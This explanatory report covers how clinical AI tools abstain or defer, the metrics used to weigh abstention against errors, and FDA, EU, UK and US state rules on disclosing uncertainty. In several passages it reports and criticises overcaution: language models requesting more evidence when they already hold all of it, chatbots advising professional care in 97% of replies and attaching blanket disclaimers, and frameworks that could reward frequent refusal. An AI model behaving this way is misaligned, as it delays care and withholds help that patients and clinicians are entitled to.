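# When clinical AI tools say "I don't know": what regulators and clinicians expect

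## What it means for a clinical AI tool to say it does not know

Clinical AI tools read medical images, estimate a patient's risk of disease, suggest treatments or answer questions about health. Many return an answer for every case they receive. Others can give no answer on a case or question and show the user that they haven't answered, which specialists call *abstention*. An abstention that passes the decision to a named person or service is a *deferral*. Abstention can protect a patient from the consequences of a wrong answer, but it gives staff more work and sometimes makes the patient wait longer.

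In November 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared EchoGo Amyloidosis, an imaging program from the British company Ultromics. It examines a single ultrasound video of the heart and reports whether the video suggests cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. If its measure of uncertainty exceeds a preset level, the physician gets a report marked "no classification" instead. This happened with 14.0% of patients in the main clinical test, according to the clearance summary (FDA, 2024). Such a report is a *no-result output*, a device's formal statement that it could not produce a finding. Retinal screening devices also issue them when a photograph is too poor to grade.

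Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. It can use *selective prediction*, which means showing only the predictions judged reliable and withholding the rest. In an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a tool scored patients in respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease, which can occur together. For some patients, it showed some of the scores and replaced another with the message "the model defers to you".

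A chatbot can ask for missing information before it commits to an answer. *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes Google's Wayfinding AI, a research prototype for people with questions about their own health. At each turn, it asks the user up to three questions and shows a best-effort answer beside them, based on what the user has typed so far. In a randomized study, 130 adults tried both the prototype and an ordinary Gemini model, and they preferred the prototype for its helpfulness and relevance. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were longer with the prototype, averaging 4.96 turns compared with 3.29 for the ordinary model.

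### The call for medical AI that can decline

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued that medical machine learning should be able to say "I don't know". Physicians ask colleagues about unusual cases, and they wanted software to prompt staff in the same way to bring in more expertise or collect more data. They examined four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016, covering diabetic eye disease, skin cancer, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and found that none had a mechanism for abstaining. An ethics commentary from the same year was titled *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don’t know*. The mathematics of abstaining is much older. Kompa and colleagues cite a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines for recognizing printed characters.

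Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) presented COMPOSER in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. The tool monitors hospital records for early signs of sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection, and labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate". *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes how the same group later deployed it in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. The deployment was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis, but that figure is for the tool as a whole and doesn't show how much the indeterminate label contributed.

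Other fields have made less progress. A 2026 review, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, found that most current systems still give a label or a probability with no information about how reliable it is.

### Why a tool declines

Sometimes the input is bad. *Automated Echocardiographic Detection of Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Akerman, Porumb and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of an earlier EchoGo product, for a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. The researchers had to drop 7 video clips that could not be read and 65 that had fewer than the 30 frames the model needs. A new recording may solve such problems, but gaps in a medical record are harder to spot. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a patient can receive a low sepsis score just because many measurements are missing,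 which may falsely reassure staff.

A clear image may also come from a patient outside the tool's scope. The FDA cleared EchoGo Amyloidosis for people aged 65 and over with heart failure, and the video should come from a scan without contrast agent. An ultrasound clip does not record whether the patient has been diagnosed with heart failure, so the physician has to apply that limit. COMPOSER instead compares each new patient's data statistically with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis, and gives no score if the data resemble neither set closely enough. Across more than 6 million prediction windows, it marked roughly 20% as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it.

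A tool can also be uncertain about a case that falls within its scope. In Akerman and colleagues' independent test, 94 of 1,284 patients (7.3%) received a "nondiagnostic" output because the model's predictions over successive stretches of the video were too uncertain. Kompa and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "uncertain", a predicted probability near 50% and an unstable estimate. They illustrate instability by refitting a simple heart disease model on 1,000 resampled datasets. Two patients had similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for the first and 15.3 for the second. They would flag the second patient as needing more information before anyone made a decision.

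A developer may also, as a matter of policy, rule out a whole class of questions, such as requests for a diagnosis from a photograph. The tool then declines easy and hard cases alike, so a user would be wrong to take the refusal as a sign that the case is difficult.

Whoever acts next needs to know which of these reasons applies, because one calls for a repeat scan and another for a specialist. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest grouping such cases by risk score and amount of missing data, with a recommendation for each group, such as ordering more laboratory tests. *Scene graph-guided uncertainty decomposition improves confidence calibration in surgical visual question answering* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about surgical video and measures three sources of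 uncertainty. The system answers only if all three are low, and otherwise names the largest one, for instance "The instrument identity is uncertain."

### The forms it takes

| Form | What the user sees | Is it abstention? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No alert and no score | No: it looks the same as a normal result |
| No-result message | "No classification", "indeterminate" | Yes |
| Confidence score | An answer with a probability or range | No: the user decides whether to rely on it |
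| Hedged answer | An answer surrounded by caveats | Disputed |
| Question back | A request for a missing fact | Yes, while no answer comes with it |
| Referral | Advice to take the case to a person or service | Yes, if it replaces the answer |

Researchers differ on when a hedged answer counts as abstention. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a study of general-purpose chatbots, count a reply as abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem in the question. A direct answer without sufficient caveats does not count. Kompa and colleagues use a looser definition, under which the tool could still show the model's output if a flag tells the physician to take a second look. Under the stricter definition, that is an answer with a warning. Two studies can therefore report very different abstention rates for the same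 behavior.

Clarifying questions need similar care. Wayfinding AI always shows a provisional answer alongside its questions, so it abstains only in part. Google Research's *SymptomAI*, which 13,917 study participants used, interviews users about their symptoms before listing possible diagnoses. Patients may not mind the delay, since laypeople interviewed for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) valued such questions even when the answer came several turns later.

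Some uncertainty never reaches the user. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a successor to COMPOSER in which a risk score in the uncertain range triggers a second program that considers sepsis alongside conditions that resemble it.

### Why a disclaimer is not abstention

Chatbots often attach a disclaimer to their replies, such as "As an AI, I cannot provide a medical diagnosis". That example comes from *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* (2026), in which GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its replies about hip X-rays. The simplest way to tell whether a tool has still answered the question is to delete the disclaimer and see if an answer remains.

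A warning that appears on nearly every reply cannot help users identify which replies to distrust. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patient questions to four chatbots and graded the 908 replies on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer to advice to seek care urgently. The chatbots advised seeing a professional in 97% of the replies, although two human raters had judged 34% of the questions to be of low urgency, suitable for self-care or a later appointment. The advice did grow more pressing as the urgency rose, so users could learn something from it about the danger they might be in, but little about whether the rest of the reply was right.

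Two smaller studies looked for a link between disclaimers and risk. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a 2025 study of ten fictional eye emergencies, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no linear correlation with its share of potentially harmful answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 attached disclaimers to at least 84% of their answers to written questions on back pain and to none of their answers about images. Each model was tested on only five image questions, and newer versions have since replaced these models. Still, the disclaimers seem to reflect habitual phrasing more than estimates of uncertainty.

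### Coverage, selective error and calibration

Suppose a tool receives 100 cases, answers 80 and gets 4 of those wrong. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it answers, is 80%. Its *selective error*, the error rate among the cases it answers, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Dividing the 4 errors by all 100 cases gives 4%, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is because it counts the 20 unanswered cases as correct. A buyer needs to know both that 95% of the tool's answers are correct and that it answers only 76% of all cases correctly.

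*Calibration* is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the tool had attached a confidence of 95% to each of its 80 answers, it would be well calibrated, because 76 were correct. At 99% it would be overconfident, because that implies about one error and there were four. Even with good calibration on average, though, a clinician who saw the same 95% on every answer could not tell from the scores which four were wrong.

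If the tool gives no sign of doubt about those four, they are *confident errors*. The harm they do depends partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A clinician who has seen dozens of correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

### Confident errors against excessive deferral

If the tool had been made to answer the 20 unanswered cases, it might have got 12 right and 8 wrong. Abstaining would then remove 8 errors but also 12 correct answers. Kompa and colleagues give a standard way to weigh the two, with a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and α, a value between 0 and 1, for an abstention. The total penalty for the 100 cases is 4 + 20α with abstention and 12 without it. Abstaining lowers the total only if α is below 0.4, meaning that an unanswered case does less than 40% of the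 harm of a wrong answer.

The FDA file on EchoGo Amyloidosis has the data to do the same calculation for real patients. The device answered for 1,001 of 1,164 people and was wrong on 122 of those, a selective error of 12.2%. The FDA summary also gives the device's accuracy with the uncertain predictions included. Those figures imply that the device withheld about 112 false alarms and about 48 correct detections. More than a third of the people in that test had the disease. If only 2.2% had it, which is the summary's estimate of prevalence, the same rates would mean about 145 false alarms avoided and two or three correct detections withheld per 1,000 patients. That looks like a good trade-off, provided that someone follows up the patients who get no classification.

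A tool can also show *excessive deferral*, which means declining or referring so often that the delay, extra work or lost care outweighs the errors avoided. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three language models 50 synthetic patient cases, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence on file for each. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, and they were not told how much evidence remained. With all the evidence, Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Some of these requests may have been reasonable, since a doctor might also have wanted a fact that the file did not contain. But the models saw identical evidence, so the patients' cases explain little of the gap between them. Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. Compared with that version,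 being able to ask or defer prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

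## What regulators ask a tool to disclose about its uncertainty

Disclosure requirements for a tool's uncertainty depend on how the law classifies the tool. In the United States, software that gives medical advice may be a medical device regulated by the FDA, decision support that Congress has exempted from device law, or a general product such as a consumer chatbot, for which state and consumer protection law matter more. Most of the rules concern what the developer tells users about the tool as a whole, and very few address what the tool should do when it cannot assess a particular patient.

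### Finding out which rules apply

A US developer can usually tell whether a tool counts as a medical device from the data it takes in, who reads its output and what the company sells it for. Software that analyzes medical images is a device, which is why EchoGo Amyloidosis needed FDA clearance. Software that works from written records and advises clinicians may be exempt. If it gives the same advice to patients, it is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against some low-risk products.

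Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended use. An activity monitor that measures the body is not a medical device if its maker doesn't intend or market it for a medical purpose. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot can answer health questions without being a device, as long as the company doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment. This is an inference, and it becomes weaker if the company starts to advertise the chatbot as a symptom checker.

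One product can also contain both exempt and regulated software. A hospital system might include an exempt list of treatment options next to a regulated program that reads scans, and the FDA would assess the scan reader as a device function.

### The exemption for decision support

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads it. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

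1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
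4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not binding, and "should" in its guidance marks a suggestion. The agency revised the guidance on January 6, 2026 without asking for public comment, and it issued a corrected version on January 29. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called the lack of public comment unusual for changes of that size. The corrected text lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might have to describe, although the article says the revision does not specifically mention artificial intelligence. The criteria apply to software of any kind.

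The first two criteria classify tools by the data they use, and the categories can be hard to tell apart in a hospital record. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device. The FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings the same way, even when the software takes them from the patient's electronic record.

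The fourth criterion contains most of what the FDA expects an exempt tool to disclose. The agency recommends that the software or its labeling state the tool's intended use, users and patients. This information should include which inputs the tool needs, how staff should obtain them and what quality they must be. A plain-language account of the tool's development should let clinicians judge whether the underlying data represent patients like their own. The developer should describe the results of validation studies, including any patient groups in whom performance was untested or varied widely.

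The FDA can class a tool as a device solely because its developer discloses too little. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It reads a radiologist's report rather than the image, is not for urgent use and comes with a summary of its performance. The FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician cannot tell which items in the record the program considered or which variables drove its recommendation, and the developer does not say whether the validation data were independent of the training data.

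Software must therefore make these disclosures to stay exempt from device regulation. The FDA does not review exempt tools before they go on sale, and the developer is the first to judge whether a tool qualifies. A hospital that buys one should ask for the validation results and the list of inputs, because there is no public clearance summary.

### Missing data and other unknowns

The FDA recommends that an exempt tool's output show the clinician what is known and unknown about the individual patient. Its examples of unknowns are "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one example that would satisfy the agency, a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease indicates whether any information it expected from the record was missing. In another, a program for chronic lung disease uses the patient's age and average daily step count, and flags days without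 a step count or large swings between days.

In both cases the program still gives its list, with a warning attached. A developer could reasonably infer that a tool may decline to make a recommendation when too much data is missing, since there would be almost no basis for anyone to review. The FDA doesn't recommend this or say how much missing data would be too much.

The examples also concern the data more than the model. Suppose the record is complete and a program rates two diagnoses as almost equally likely. The FDA wants the clinician to understand how the program applied its logic to the patient, and a good explanation might show that the two diagnoses were close. But the agency does not ask for a confidence score from exempt tools, and it sets no standard for calibration.

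It does ask developers to avoid information overload by starting with the details that matter most for the decision. That advice is also sensible for warnings about missing data, because hospital records nearly always lack something, and a notice about every empty field would be as uninformative as a blanket disclaimer.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options may replace the clinician's choice, and the FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output. The 2026 guidance relaxes this position when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In that case, the FDA will exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The policy covers, for example, a program that names one diagnosis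 because the alternatives are highly improbable.

A selective prediction tool that hides low-confidence options may end up showing only one, even though the hidden options could be clinically appropriate. The FDA does not discuss this case, but its wording would make it hard for a developer to claim the policy for such a tool. Displaying a message in place of each hidden option, as Jabbour and colleagues did in their experiment, would at least show the clinician that the list is incomplete.

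The policy also doesn't cover urgent decisions. In the FDA's examples, a small change in timing is enough for the agency to regulate a tool it would otherwise tolerate.

| Tool for clinicians | Version the FDA does not intend to regulate | Version that remains a regulated device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart risk calculator | Predicts future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
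| Back pain pathway | Sorts patients with chronic low back pain | Sorts patients with acute pain after trauma |
| Lung transplant risk | Estimates 90-day and one-year mortality for planning | Predicts in-hospital mortality from near real-time measurements, to guide escalation |

The FDA's reason is automation bias. Clinicians who must act at once have too little time to weigh other information, so they cannot independently review the basis of a recommendation. By the same reasoning, the FDA treats stroke and sepsis alarms as devices, even if they use only written records. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. It also did not specify when a decision counts as time-critical. The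 table's examples are clear cases at either extreme, but a tool that predicts deterioration over the next three days would fall between them.

The FDA's account of automation bias includes errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. If a tool abstains without showing it, staff may take the lack of an alert as reassurance. The FDA does not draw this conclusion in its guidance, but the risk is a good reason for developers to make every abstention visible.

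### Advice for patients

The FDA's guidance says little about decision support for patients, and Covington describes it as silent on the subject. The FDA does state that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. For everything else, it refers developers to older policies on mobile apps, wellness products and software, and promises to add examples as such tools evolve.

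The guidance does not address how patients should learn that a tool's output is uncertain. The fourth criterion assumes a trained reader with time to check the evidence, which a patient usually can't do. If a symptom checker reported that an input value was missing, many users would not know whether that mattered. They would need to be told what to do next, such as repeat the measurement or call a nurse, and the guidance does not address this either.

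### The FDA's draft for AI-enabled devices

The FDA asks for more information about tools that do not qualify for the exemption. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what manufacturers should include in a marketing submission, the file they send to the agency for permission to sell a device. The FDA issued this guidance as a draft in January 2025 and placed the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a year that ended on September 30. Two days later, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. Developers should check for a final version before relying on the draft's details. Even a final version would be nonbinding, although parts of the draft describe binding regulations, such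 as the duty to supply adequate directions for use.

#### Three meanings of uncertainty

The draft uses terms for uncertainty to describe several different quantities, and a developer can report one fully and omit another.

The FDA wants every performance estimate to come with a confidence interval. If a device detects 90% of cases in a test on 200 people with the disease, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%. With 800 people, it narrows to about 88% to 92%. The larger study gives a more precise estimate of the device's average performance, but it does not make the device's result for the next patient any more certain.

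The agency also recommends studying repeatability and reproducibility where feasible. Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when repeated under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change, such as the operator or machine. The draft suggests summarizing both with the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. If repeat scans of one patient produce an average score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the coefficient of variation is 10%. With a cutoff of 0.55 and normally distributed scores, about one scan in six would change that patient's result from negative to positive. For a borderline case, this is much more informative to a user than the average accuracy.

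To abstain, a tool usually needs a measure of its confidence in the individual prediction. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe "the statistical confidence level of predictions" and any other measures of uncertainty, where applicable. It also recommends that manufacturers explain to the agency how they chose any thresholds and whether they calibrated the model's output. However, the draft's main passage on the uncertainty of outputs is about the value of this information to FDA reviewers. The agency does not recommend showing clinicians a confidence level for each patient.

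The reference standard used to test a device may itself be uncertain. When specialists disagree about the correct diagnosis, the test data contain errors or ambiguous cases. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe this uncertainty and to explain how they handled equivocal or missing results. Reviewers need this information to tell whether a device abstained on cases where the specialists also disagreed, which may be appropriate.

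#### Lost inputs and known limitations

The draft comes closest to addressing abstention in its advice on labeling. Some devices cannot produce an output if they lose part of their input, and the FDA recommends that the labeling explain how such a loss may affect performance. It also asks for instructions on preparing the data, a list of compatible equipment and acceptable ways of acquiring images or signals. A clinic can check this information before buying, because it can expect unreliable answers or none at all if its scanner is not on the list.

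An appendix shows what this could look like in a public summary for an imaginary program that screens adults for "Disease X" from a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The program checks the recording's quality, tells the user whether it meets the program's requirements, and displays an error message if it does not. The error message is effectively a no-result output, but it covers only bad input. The draft's recommendations on labeling, validation and monitoring do not include withholding a prediction because the model is unsure.

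The summary also includes a useful warning that a negative result should not rule out further non-invasive evaluation in a patient at high risk of the disease. The device gives an answer, but the labeling limits how much clinicians should rely on it. A busy clinician may not remember that limit.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to describe all known limitations, including those too minor to require a formal warning. For example, if the training set included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a clinician should know this when the model suggests that form as the diagnosis. The draft's optional "model card", a short standardized description of a device, has room for known failure modes, gaps in the data and circumstances in which real inputs will differ from the development data. An abstention rate would fit beside these, but the template does not include one. The 2024 EchoGo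 Amyloidosis summary reported the device's share of "no classification" results without such a prompt.

A device's inputs can change after it goes on sale. In its draft, the FDA suggests that manufacturers watch for changes in the patients, in users' behavior and in the data, including missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types. A rising share of cases without a result could be an early sign of any of these changes, but the draft does not list it. The FDA also does not generally require a monitoring plan in the submission for most devices that resemble an existing product.

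#### When disclosure is not enough

In the draft, the FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough on its own to control it. The FDA specifically includes the risk that a device performs poorly in some of the patients it is meant for. The warning applies to much of what regulators ask for.

An imaging tool might miss many cases in people with a pacemaker. The manufacturer could say so in the manual, but each patient's safety would then depend on the user having read and remembered it. The FDA notes elsewhere in the draft that poor performance in a subgroup can make a device unsafe for that group and narrow its acceptable use. The manufacturer could exclude these patients from the intended use, or it could build the tool to detect a pacemaker and withhold a result. The second option is an inference from the FDA's reasoning, and somebody would still have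 to examine the patients left without a result.

Disclosure can also fail when users misunderstand it. If a manufacturer relies on information to control a risk, the FDA recommends testing whether users can find, understand and apply that information. For a complex device, this might mean a clinical study that records how users interpreted each output and what they did next. The agency expects more problems when users have little training in reading model outputs or must act urgently. It also says that poorly designed explanations and visual aids can significantly mislead users. For example, a confidence bar might look precise but bear little relation to actual accuracy.

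In the same appendix, the FDA says that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. This is weak evidence of safety. Information about uncertainty should make users more willing to rely on a tool's good answers and less willing to rely on its bad ones, and a general rise in willingness doesn't show that it did.

The FDA therefore wants some devices tested together with their users. A standalone test compares the device's output with the correct answer. In a reader study, clinicians interpret cases with and without the device, and researchers compare the results. The FDA describes reader studies as the usual main test for AI that assists with medical images. If a tool abstains, only a reader study can show what clinicians do with the unanswered cases. They might examine them with extra care or assume that the tool found nothing. The draft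 does not mention abstention in this passage, so manufacturers must decide for themselves whether to include such cases in the study. A separate appendix covers quality filters that may discard difficult cases before the accuracy test.

### Generative AI is still under discussion

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed these devices in November 2024 and mental health products a year later. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) released a non-binding discussion paper asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards.

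The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed approach to risk in which the FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supports the idea but wants it refined. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

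Abstention would affect both parts of such an assessment. A chatbot that passes uncertain cases to a nurse acts less independently than one that always answers, so deferral might lower its risk rating. But the second part, as the Chamber describes it, concerns incorrect outputs, so it might miss the harm done when a chatbot refuses to discuss chest pain. The resulting delay could be as dangerous as false reassurance. A framework that overlooked this would encourage developers to build chatbots that refuse too often.

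The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) article *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the FDA's approach "competency-based". Physicians have to recognize the limits of their competence, and a regulator could reasonably test a chatbot for the same ability, though it is not yet clear whether the FDA will. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS, so its position may change.

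### Decision support inside health records

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that sell certified electronic health record systems to give users a standard set of facts about any predictive decision support they supply with those systems. These "source attributes" include known risks and limitations, uses the developer cautions against, and measures of validity and fairness. The rule covers some tools that are exempt from device regulation and is one of the few that require disclosure about them.

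Like a model card, the source attributes describe the tool rather than the individual patient. A physician can look up how well a readmission score performed in testing, but the rule does not require the screen to show when a patient's score rests on incomplete data. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the source attribute requirement as part of a wider cut in certification rules. A hospital that relies on source attributes should check whether the requirement still applies and consider writing the same items into its purchase contract.

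### European Union

An AI tool for diagnosis or treatment in the European Union comes under two sets of rules. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies, requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of their devices' accuracy, and software makers to reduce the risks that follow from a single fault. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

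Three articles of the Act bear on uncertainty:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The instructions must also help users interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system.
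- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and resilience to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means.

A no-result output could help a manufacturer meet all of these requirements. It warns the user about a limitation when it matters, and it can serve as a fail-safe when the input is faulty. But the Act does not mention abstention in these articles. Article 14 instead lets the person decide not to use the system's output. A manufacturer could comply with a tool that answers every case, provided that its accuracy is appropriate and the user can recognize and reject a bad answer. Automation bias makes the second condition harder to meet.

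*MDCG 2025-6*, a non-binding set of questions and answers from EU device and AI authorities, treats the AI Act as a supplement to device law. It lets manufacturers combine the documentation for both.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028. In a separate reform of device law, the European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these articles would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers planning for 2028 should keep track of that proposal, since the duties might apply to them through device law instead.

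### United Kingdom and World Health Organization

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose under general device regulations from 2002. Together with the FDA and Health Canada, it has published voluntary guiding principles on good machine learning practice and on transparency. In its 2025 draft, the FDA builds on both sets, including the principle that developers should test the human and the AI as a team.

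The National Health Service in England also sets safety standards for health software, including DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log and a documented case that the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither was written for AI, but both suit abstention quite well. A team working through the hazards would have to ask what happens to a patient when the software returns no result and who notices, which most disclosure rules don't require.

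British and American policies on generative AI are equally unsettled. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* covers a Boston conference where regulators from both countries discussed frameworks better suited to such products.

In its guidance on the ethics and governance of large generative models in health care, the World Health Organization (WHO) warns that these models can produce false or incomplete statements and that clinicians and patients may trust them too readily. WHO guidance does not bind developers, but governments without their own AI rules may draw on it.

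### State laws on health chatbots

Some US states regulate what a chatbot must tell people. California's AB 3030 applies to clinics, physicians' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The notice helps patients reach a person, but the law doesn't require it to indicate how certain the AI was.

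Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which people use for social interaction. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. The subject of the conversation triggers the referral, so the chatbot has to make it even if the model is confident in its reply.

### Requirements compared

In the last column, "stated" means the text itself describes a tool giving no answer, and "inferred" means abstaining would be one way to meet a broader requirement.

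| Rule or guidance | What it requires or recommends | Legal force | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act, fourth criterion | Clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation | Binding condition of the exemption | Inferred |
| FDA guidance on decision support, 2026 | Show missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Final, nonbinding | Inferred; in the examples the tool still answers |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, 2025 | Explain lost inputs, limitations and statistical confidence | Draft, nonbinding | Stated for lost or poor input; inferred for an unsure model |
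| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, 2026 | Asks for comments | None | Undecided |
| Federal rule on certified health records | Disclose known risks, limitations and cautioned uses | Binding on certified developers; removal proposed in 2025 | Inferred |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | State limits of accuracy; reduce risks from faults | Binding | Inferred |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Disclose accuracy and what reduces it; allow human override | Binding; high-risk duties for devices postponed to August 2028 | Inferred |
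| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Log hazards and justify remaining risks | Binding in England | Inferred |
| WHO guidance on generative models | Warns of false statements and excessive trust | Advisory | Inferred |
| California AB 3030 | Disclose AI authorship and how to reach a human | Binding on health facilities | Not required |
| California SB 243 | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts | Binding on companion chatbot operators | Referral stated, whatever the model's confidence |

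## Choosing the point at which a tool should decline

Regulators leave developers to decide how unsure a tool must be before it declines. Under the standard method, a tool should answer only when the expected loss from its best answer is lower than the expected loss from sending the case to a person. Specialists call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who first wrote on the subject in 1957 and described the optimum in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

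### Comparing the cost of each output

Suppose a tool estimates the probability *p* that a patient has a disease. A missed disease counts as a loss of 50, a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a human review as a loss of 0.5. The units could be money or some measure of harm, since only the ratios matter. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

| Output | Average cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
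| "Clear" | 50 × *p* | *p* is below 0.01 |
| "Disease" | 1 × (1 − *p*) | *p* is above 0.5 |
| Abstain | 0.5 | *p* is between 0.01 and 0.5 |

For a patient with *p* = 0.03, the average loss is 1.5 for a "clear" result, 0.97 for a "disease" result and 0.5 for a review, so the tool should abstain. The limits for abstaining are the values of *p* at which an answer has the same average loss as a review: 50*p* = 0.5 gives 0.01, and 1 − *p* = 0.5 gives 0.5. Because a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should clear a patient only if the probability of no disease is at least 99%, but it can report disease if the probability of disease is just over 50%.

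If a review carries a loss of only 0.1, the same calculation gives limits of 0.002 and 0.9, so the tool should abstain for most values of *p*. As the loss from a review rises, the range for abstaining narrows, and it disappears when that loss reaches about 0.98. A tool that had to answer every case would switch from "clear" to "disease" at *p* = 1/51, or about 0.02, where either answer has an expected loss of 50/51. The expected loss of the better answer is never higher than this, so a review with a greater loss is never worthwhile.

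The rule is simpler when both errors carry a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of *c*. The tool answers only if its preferred answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2, so the tool reports disease if the probability of disease is above 0.8, clears the patient if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. If *c* reaches 0.5, abstaining no longer reduces the expected penalty, because the preferred answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

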